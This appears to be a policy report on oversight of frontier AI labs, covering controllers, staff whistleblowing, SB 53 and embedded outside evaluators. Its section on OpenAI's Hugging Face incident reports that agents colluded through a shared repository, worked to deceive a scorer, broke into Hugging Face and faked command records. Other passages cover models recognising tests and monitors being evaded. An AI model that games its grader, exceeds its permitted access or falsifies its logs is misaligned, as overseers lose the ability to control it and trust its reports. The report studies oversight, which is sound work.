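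| Lab | Who controls it | Framework score, 2025 | Framework score without governance | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust elects most directors, founders control the general vote | 34% | 29% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Foundation appoints the directors | 33% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 21% | 23% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | 20% | 23% | 2.01 |
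| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | 16% | 16% | 0.65 |

The fourth column averages SaferAI's three areas other than governance. It excludes governance because labs get credit there for boards and oversight bodies, so a lab with shared control scores well partly because it has shared control. Without governance, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind falls from 14 percentage points to 6. Removing the governance grade from the Safety Index makes much less difference.

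Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in both assessments, but a random ranking of the five labs would put these two on top one time in ten. The second assessment adds little independent support because it looks at many of the same company documents. Anthropic is also an awkward example of shared control because its founders hold a voting majority.

The claim looks weaker when more companies are included. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% for their frameworks and Nvidia 16%, all below Meta and Google DeepMind, though none of the three has a controlling shareholder. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to Abu Dhabi's ruling family, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework. Spreading shares among many investors does not seem to produce a better framework. If structure matters, a body with a safety mission and some power over the company is more likely to help.

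A company's score can also change while the same person remains in control. In the previous Safety Index, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026, Meta ranked fourth and xAI seventh, although the same two men were still in charge. In the meantime, Meta had published a fuller framework, and xAI had for the first time failed to answer the institute's survey.

The labs' founders may explain the pattern better than the labs' structures do. Anthropic's founders were worried about catastrophic risks before they designed the trust, and that worry could have produced both the trust and the higher scores. Researchers would need to see many labs change their structure while their leaders, products and legal duties stayed the same to separate the effects of founders and structure. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring comes closest, but new laws and much more capable models arrived around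 the same time.

The ratings also do not directly measure safety. They depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and companies are "not required to make very much public", as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. The Future of Life Institute accepts official reports as truthful because it cannot check them. Its index also gives credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence, which a company could reasonably decline to do. SaferAI scored written promises whether or not companies kept them, and noted that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without the test results it had promised to share.

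The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore received the second-highest score when it was already losing control of its agents. The ratings are stronger evidence that xAI and Google DeepMind disclose too little about who makes decisions than that control by one person makes a lab dangerous.

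### The case for one person in charge

When one person controls a lab, it is obvious whom to hold responsible for its decisions. Because Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, for example, he cannot plausibly say that its board forced him to release a model.

A controller can also accept losses that other chief executives could not. Zuckerberg has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite complaints from investors. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Axios reported, and its shareholders could not have dismissed Musk over the loss. Each man presumably wants to survive as much as anyone else does, and either could also shelve a profitable model or, in an emergency, order a halt while a committee would still be discussing one.

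These advantages depend on what the controller wants. The losses at Meta and SpaceX came from spending on expansion, so they show only that the companies could afford caution. Knowing who is responsible is also less useful when nobody inside the company can dismiss that person.

Labs probably differ more from one another when individuals control them, since each lab follows one person's judgement. This greater variation makes the world less safe if a single bad decision can do more damage than a good one can prevent, even if the average controller is as careful as the average board. A reckless controller can release a model that harms people everywhere, while a cautious one can hold back only one lab. Some people still welcome the variation because an unusual leader might change course if the whole industry is heading for disaster.

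The person in control can also change their mind. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and he launched xAI the same year. xAI then took on a legal duty to the public and dropped it the following year, which the press didn't notice for about 15 months. By contrast, OpenAI's attempt to end its nonprofit's control met months of public opposition and failed.

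Shared control can make the reversal of a promise slower and more visible if someone outside management has to consent to it, but it does not guarantee that promises last. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did so even though its board has to approve changes to its framework.

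A controlling founder could create that protection and keep control of the rest of the company. Zuckerberg, for example, could give an independent committee the right to approve releases of Meta's most capable models, and write into the company's charter that nobody can abolish the committee or replace its members without its consent. Google's advisory council had no such protection, and Google dissolved it after nine days.

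## How do employees act as a check, and what limits them?

Even a founder who controls every shareholder vote needs people to build the models. Employees have no formal right to stop a release, but they can report a problem, make it public or refuse to work.

### What staff know and what they can withhold

Employees usually see problems first. At OpenAI, a team noticed the agents' messages two months before the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain. Directors usually learn of such problems only if staff report them.

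Labs also find it hard to replace the people who train and test their models. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the board gave in the next day. But a company can more easily cope with losing a few specialists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 remained by August. He described those who left as "sort of individually giving up".

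Employees may be losing some of this bargaining power, because a lab has less to fear from a walkout if its models do most of the research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by lab employees, warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

### Raising a concern internally

An internal report breaks no confidentiality rule, and it can go the same day to someone with the authority to act. But the recipient has to recognise the danger, which OpenAI's responders failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

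Bypassing management to take concerns to the board is riskier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its technology, and later shared it with some directors. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said the company had told him that the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that the concerns he took to the board had led to his departure.

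### Petitions

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the count later rose to 1,171. The signatories included 394 OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom the company had just dismissed.

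The petition did little to challenge management at OpenAI or Anthropic. It asks nothing of employers, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) that both companies publicly endorsed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further and commented that labs should start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved.

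Signing meant more at Meta because Mark Zuckerberg took a different view. Huxiu reported that, on the day of the endorsements, he argued that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger. Yet Meta's chief scientist and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, both signed. Zuckerberg can overrule them, but he can no longer claim that his own experts see no need for a way to slow down.

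Petitions put more pressure on a company when they are about its own conduct. In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But the contract was a small part of Google's business, and giving up a flagship model would cost a lab far more.

### Speaking to outside experts

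Outside experts, whose jobs don't depend on the employee's managers, can judge a technical concern. But they often need confidential information to do so, and a company can dismiss an employee for sharing it.

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been posting regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in at the company's request. Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on its safety team.

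OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

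The three had published their letter the day before. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), its internal Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, and gave a separate account of each case:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while he was doing that job.
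- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which means that people can follow a model's reasoning and notice if it plans something harmful. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and discussed the work with board members.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. The letter says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

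The letter also denies that any of the three leaked information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which reported on 1 September that a new technique might make the model harder to monitor.

The main dispute is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the researchers "violated clear policies", while the letter describes norms that seemed to change after the fact. The letter denies the leak outright but is more guarded about the other accusations, saying that the three do not "believe" they went beyond their jobs and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies. The researchers could have broken a rule in good faith, or OpenAI could have applied a rule more strictly to people it had come to distrust.

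OpenAI has good reasons to protect information about its models' weaknesses, and employment law may limit what it can say about former staff. But employees who don't know what the three former employees did wrong may avoid outside evaluators altogether, even when OpenAI wants them to cooperate. The SSC could read the investigation's findings and tell staff whether the rules had been clear, without publishing personal details.

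Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop its promise to place outside assessors in the company. OpenAI has not dropped the promise, and it began a pilot in November. But assessors will learn less if the employees they meet are afraid to talk.

### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left his pretraining job at Anthropic after four months. He gave up his equity and announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate but did not call it fake. He thought researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move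 faster if they stopped.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for action, but Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election. The article also quotes a senior Democrat who thought that such extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them. The speaker of New York's City Council asked Coxon to testify at an October hearing on AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

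Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

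David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public in early October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years there. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies needed the rigour of nuclear plants and that OpenAI's culture was "broken". He mainly criticised iterative deployment, the company's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

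Robinson's criticism is easier to test than Coxon's because it concerns a method that OpenAI openly uses. The break-in happened during internal testing, so an early release did not help find it, though OpenAI can fairly reply that some problems appear only in real use.

People who resign in public often have to choose between being vague and revealing secrets. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* faulted them for offering few details, but the agreements covered those details.

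### Reporting to a regulator

A regulator can demand documents that journalists and evaluators cannot. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's employment agreements, which they said could penalise staff for talking to the authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. No federal agency had the job of deciding whether a model was too dangerous, so the whistleblowers complained about gag clauses, which securities law prohibits.

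California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects lab employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, and it may not use contracts to stop them from doing so. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

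The largest labs must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They have to give the person who made a report monthly updates, and they normally have to share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

SB 53 therefore protects some warnings about dangerous but legal conduct, but it leaves out many of the people and disclosures described above. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he may not have qualified, and the law doesn't protect anyone's posts on X. Korbak probably had the right kind of job, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR. An engineer who noticed the agents' messages in May 2026 would have needed grounds to connect them to a catastrophe or a breach of the law.

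California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any role, but the report must concern a suspected legal violation. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company listed on the stock market. It would protect an employee who reported that the company had lied to investors about a model's dangers, but not one who objected to a risk the company had described accurately.

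Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would close much of this gap by protecting employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. Congress was not close to a broad response on AI in September 2026, when Solender described lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

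### When staff side with management

Employees can also weaken oversight. OpenAI's staff defeated their own board in 2023, and a staff petition helped end Google's outside advisory council in 2019.

Most lab employees own shares or expect to receive them, so a long delay to a profitable model could cost them money. A stock market listing makes it easier for them to sell the shares they already own, which gives them more freedom to leave, but the shares they have yet to earn still give them a reason to stay. Anthropic's employees also hold Class E stock, which could let them help the founders overrule the company's trust.

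If the most worried employees resign, those who remain will tend to be more comfortable with management's plans and less likely to oppose them in a later staff vote or petition.

### Should worried employees leave?

On 8 October 2026, the dismissed researchers published a letter that called safety staff "a frontline defense" and urged former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. The same day, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

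An employee who leaves a lab deprives it of their skill and reputation, and can criticise it without risking their job. Coxon got more attention in one night than most safety researchers get in a career. But his knowledge of the labs will soon be out of date, and his former employer can replace him with someone less worried. Hubinger was just as blunt and still leads a team that can influence Anthropic's models. His example weakens the claim that people must leave to speak honestly, though the dismissals at OpenAI suggest that not every safety researcher can count on the same tolerance.

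Bengio's advice is most convincing for people who make models more capable, as Coxon did, because their work adds to the danger they fear. It is less convincing for those who monitor models or investigate incidents, because directors and outside evaluators depend on them, and a lab that lost them might carry on with less warning of trouble. These employees have a stronger reason to leave if management ignores their findings or uses their names to reassure the public about launches they consider unsafe.

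Either choice would have more effect if employees made it together, because a lab can absorb individual departures far more easily than a joint walkout. Employees could agree in advance on what would make them stop work, such as a lab releasing a model over the SSC's objection, and tell management before it happens.

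## What can outside evaluators see, and what can they change?

A third-party evaluator doesn't depend on a lab's managers for a salary or a promotion, but the lab usually provides everything it examines. The evaluator can rarely, if ever, stop a release. Its influence comes from what it tells the company and what it can publish.

### Four kinds of check

Evaluators do four different jobs, and a lab that has arranged for one of them may have done nothing about the others.

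Outside evaluators most often test a model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone break into a network. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model to several outside testers. They included METR, the security firm Pattern Labs, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also took part. They are now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), respectively.

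A low score doesn't prove that a model is harmless. Models now work through software that gives them tools and tracks long tasks, and OpenAI points out that this software can change their performance. Evaluators therefore need time to build it well. They also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI has given some testers models with fewer safeguards and let several of them read the models' reasoning.

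These tests carry their own risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during outside cyber tests. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) had meant to keep its tests offline, while AISI had allowed internet access so the agents could find their own tools.

Evaluators also test safeguards by trying to get past them. CAISI and AISI have worked with OpenAI on capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits them with concrete improvements. Outsiders can probably change a lab's behaviour most easily through this kind of testing, because finding a way around a filter gives engineers a specific fault to fix and rarely forces the company to cancel a launch.

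Third, outside evaluators review a lab's own risk report to check the company's argument that a model is safe enough. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had previously had.

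The fourth job is investigating incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

### What makes a check worth having

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack, so a rule requiring outside tests before every release would not have covered it.

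Even early access to the right model doesn't show evaluators how the lab uses and monitors it, and much of the risk depends on that. A lab might have a dangerous model and good monitoring, or a safer model that staff use with the monitors switched off. To tell these situations apart, evaluators need internal documents, records of how staff use the model, and conversations with the people who run the monitors.

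Payment matters less in current practice than one might expect, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to invite it back. METR, for example, does not take money from labs for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models.

Labs usually reserve the right to remove confidential information from a report before it is published. This is reasonable for security details and trade secrets, but a lab could also use it to hide embarrassing evidence. A good agreement lets the evaluator say that something was removed and whether it matters.

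Finally, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks give evaluators no veto, a bad finding needs to reach someone who can act on it. US Senator Richard Blumenthal raised this problem in September 2026, when his office asked OpenAI what role the company's Safety and Security Committee had played in overseeing its work with independent auditors (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

### A risk report under review

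In October 2025, METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report. The report covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, received written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

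METR agreed with the overall assessment but raised concerns about the argument. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with the internal and external reviews, though not with every concern, and noted possible improvements in an appendix. It thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish rather than wait.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw the full report and the draft internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. This time METR also judged the redactions, considering how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly balanced them against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing material was important.

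METR again broadly accepted the conclusion that the risk was low. According to an automated summary on PulseAugur, it disagreed mainly about the strength of the evidence, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised some alignment tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring, and Anthropic might have missed some misbehaviour.

Anthropic then rewrote parts of the report. METR began with the 11 February version and also reviewed a revised version that it received on 3 March. On 12 March METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. It expected Anthropic's public report to follow the revised version, and promised another review if further changes affected its opinions.

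In May, Anthropic and METR repeated this process for another report, on the risk that Anthropic's models could automate AI research. METR again published an original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the report containing five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

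Publishing both reviews is good practice because it lets readers see what the reviewer thought before the company responded. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in early February, so customers had been using it for about five weeks when the review appeared. METR changed the published case for the model's safety but had no opportunity to affect the launch. It was also examining Anthropic's argument, using mostly evidence Anthropic had supplied. A reviewer in that position can find a weak step in the argument more easily than a danger the company never considered.

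### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, METR agreed to investigate how the company's agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their findings and their terms of access on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

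The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed came from the final week of that period.

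The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. For their first report, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, including some they already had. They estimated that the final set covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board that week. They spent six days on site in total and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

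The investigation explained the attack in detail. OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of data as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there.

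Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flags. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on deceiving a scorer that would have accepted their answers, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas The Decoder had reported in July that they broke in to steal solutions.

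They also found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. These were small, obvious experiments, but they matter because future investigations will depend on the same kind of record.

OpenAI kept many of the most important questions out of scope. Wijk and colleagues could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess the company's safeguards, its investigation, or its plans to prevent a recurrence. They could not run experiments on the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and ended access even for its own researchers.

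Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. It missed data, sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and could in principle have lied to them. The investigators checked what they could by hand and disclosed how much they had to take on trust.

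OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited raw quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report had more than 100. The investigators said that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a report like theirs might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but the admission shows how a lab can influence an evaluator without paying or threatening it.

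OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page outside report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR did not see the company's account before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore got a much better explanation of one week in July but had to rely on OpenAI for nearly everything before and after it.

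### How much assurance current checks provide

An audit independently checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for comparing such checks. Its AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, time-limited audits of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require deeper access and rely less on what the company says.

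Both of METR's cases belong near the bottom of this scale. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it relied on Anthropic's documents and answers. At OpenAI it had unusually good raw evidence, but the company chose the period, retrieved the data and vouched that the transcripts were unredacted. An evaluator who can search a lab's systems without asking for each document would rank higher. No current arrangement seems close to AAL-4, because a determined lab could probably hide a model or a training run from its evaluators.

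Current checks also lack an agreed standard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them, then publish the results. A lab might claim that its models have never tried to undermine its controls during internal use. Testing specific claims is narrower than applying a general standard for safe development, but it would make clear what a favourable report had established.

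### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to its employees'. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman followed on 12 September with a pledge of "ongoing, employee-like access" at OpenAI. Companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

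Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the confidential evidence and share reasoned conclusions. METR's team had started at Anthropic by 15 October. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, are also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

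Six METR employees received company computers and desks at Anthropic. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

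OpenAI's pilot, announced a month later, divides the work among four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at the company for four months. They are investigating whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also intends to test the company's monitors again.
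- **Transluce**, a research lab, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, since OpenAI gives each group only the access it thinks the group's assessment needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. That work may well make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent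 check.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that outsiders most need from staff.

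| Check | Time | What evaluators can use | What the lab can keep out of public reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report | About a month | Full report, draft internal critique, written answers | Sensitive passages, with METR commenting on the redactions |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Six days | About 1,300 transcripts, agents' messages, nine researchers | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
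| METR's team at Anthropic | Since October 2026 | Internal tools, almost on a par with Anthropic's risk team | Certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed |

Google and Meta cooperated with METR's assessment of internal use in early 2026, but that was a one-off covering two months. Neither has announced anything as extensive as METR's position at Anthropic.

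### Four objections

Critics object most to the evaluators' dependence on the labs' goodwill. A company can decline to invite evaluators, narrow their questions or end the arrangement. By 4 December, less than three weeks into its pilot, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the work, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo said this might prevent a definite answer on whether models can act against their users.

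The evaluators' best reply is that they can make such limits public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential. Apollo used the right within weeks, which suggests it has some value. OpenAI can also point out that it twice invited METR back and gave it more data each time, instead of limiting METR to the original two days. But publicity only helps if the company cares about criticism. A legal right of access would be more dependable, especially after an incident, when a lab has the most to hide.

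Short testing windows are easier to fix. METR substantially expanded and revised its investigation after each return visit, which is good evidence that two days were too few. Apollo's four months should allow more thorough work, but with a fixed term the company also knows when the scrutiny will end. METR's position at Anthropic looks better suited to a lab where staff train and use new models year-round.

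Models that recognise tests pose a harder problem. They may behave well during a test but differently in ordinary use, and giving evaluators more time for the same tests won't help much. Embedded evaluators can instead study records of training and everyday internal use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. This is probably the strongest argument for putting evaluators inside a lab. The approach still requires complete records and model reasoning that people can follow, and Korbak and colleagues warned in October that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

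There are also very few qualified evaluators. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, assessed four companies at once and investigated OpenAI's agents, and it is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it made a systematic mistake or lost the trust of one large lab, no one could easily replace it. Evaluators and labs recruit from the same small group of people. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI between two periods at OpenAI. OpenAI has responded to the risk of potential conflicts of interest with rules on disclosure and cooling-off periods.

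Labs sometimes cite the shortage of evaluators as a reason for moving slowly. Evaluators can answer that lack of access has held them back more than lack of staff, and that reading a company's internal records takes fewer people than building a full set of tests. Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows one way to expand the supply. Large consulting firms have thousands of staff who know how to examine a company's controls, though few of them are likely to know how a model might fake good behaviour. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Labs could make tests more repeatable by giving a second team the same data but not the first team's conclusions.

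## What do other industries show about auditors and outside boards?

AI labs have had outside evaluators for only a few years, and nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of different ways to choose or pay them. Economists have run such a trial on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Finance, nuclear power, aviation, social media and Danish industry have decades of experience with other kinds of check, but no experiments of that quality.

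### Who should pay the auditor?

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

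The researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly chose about half of 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities and put them under new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
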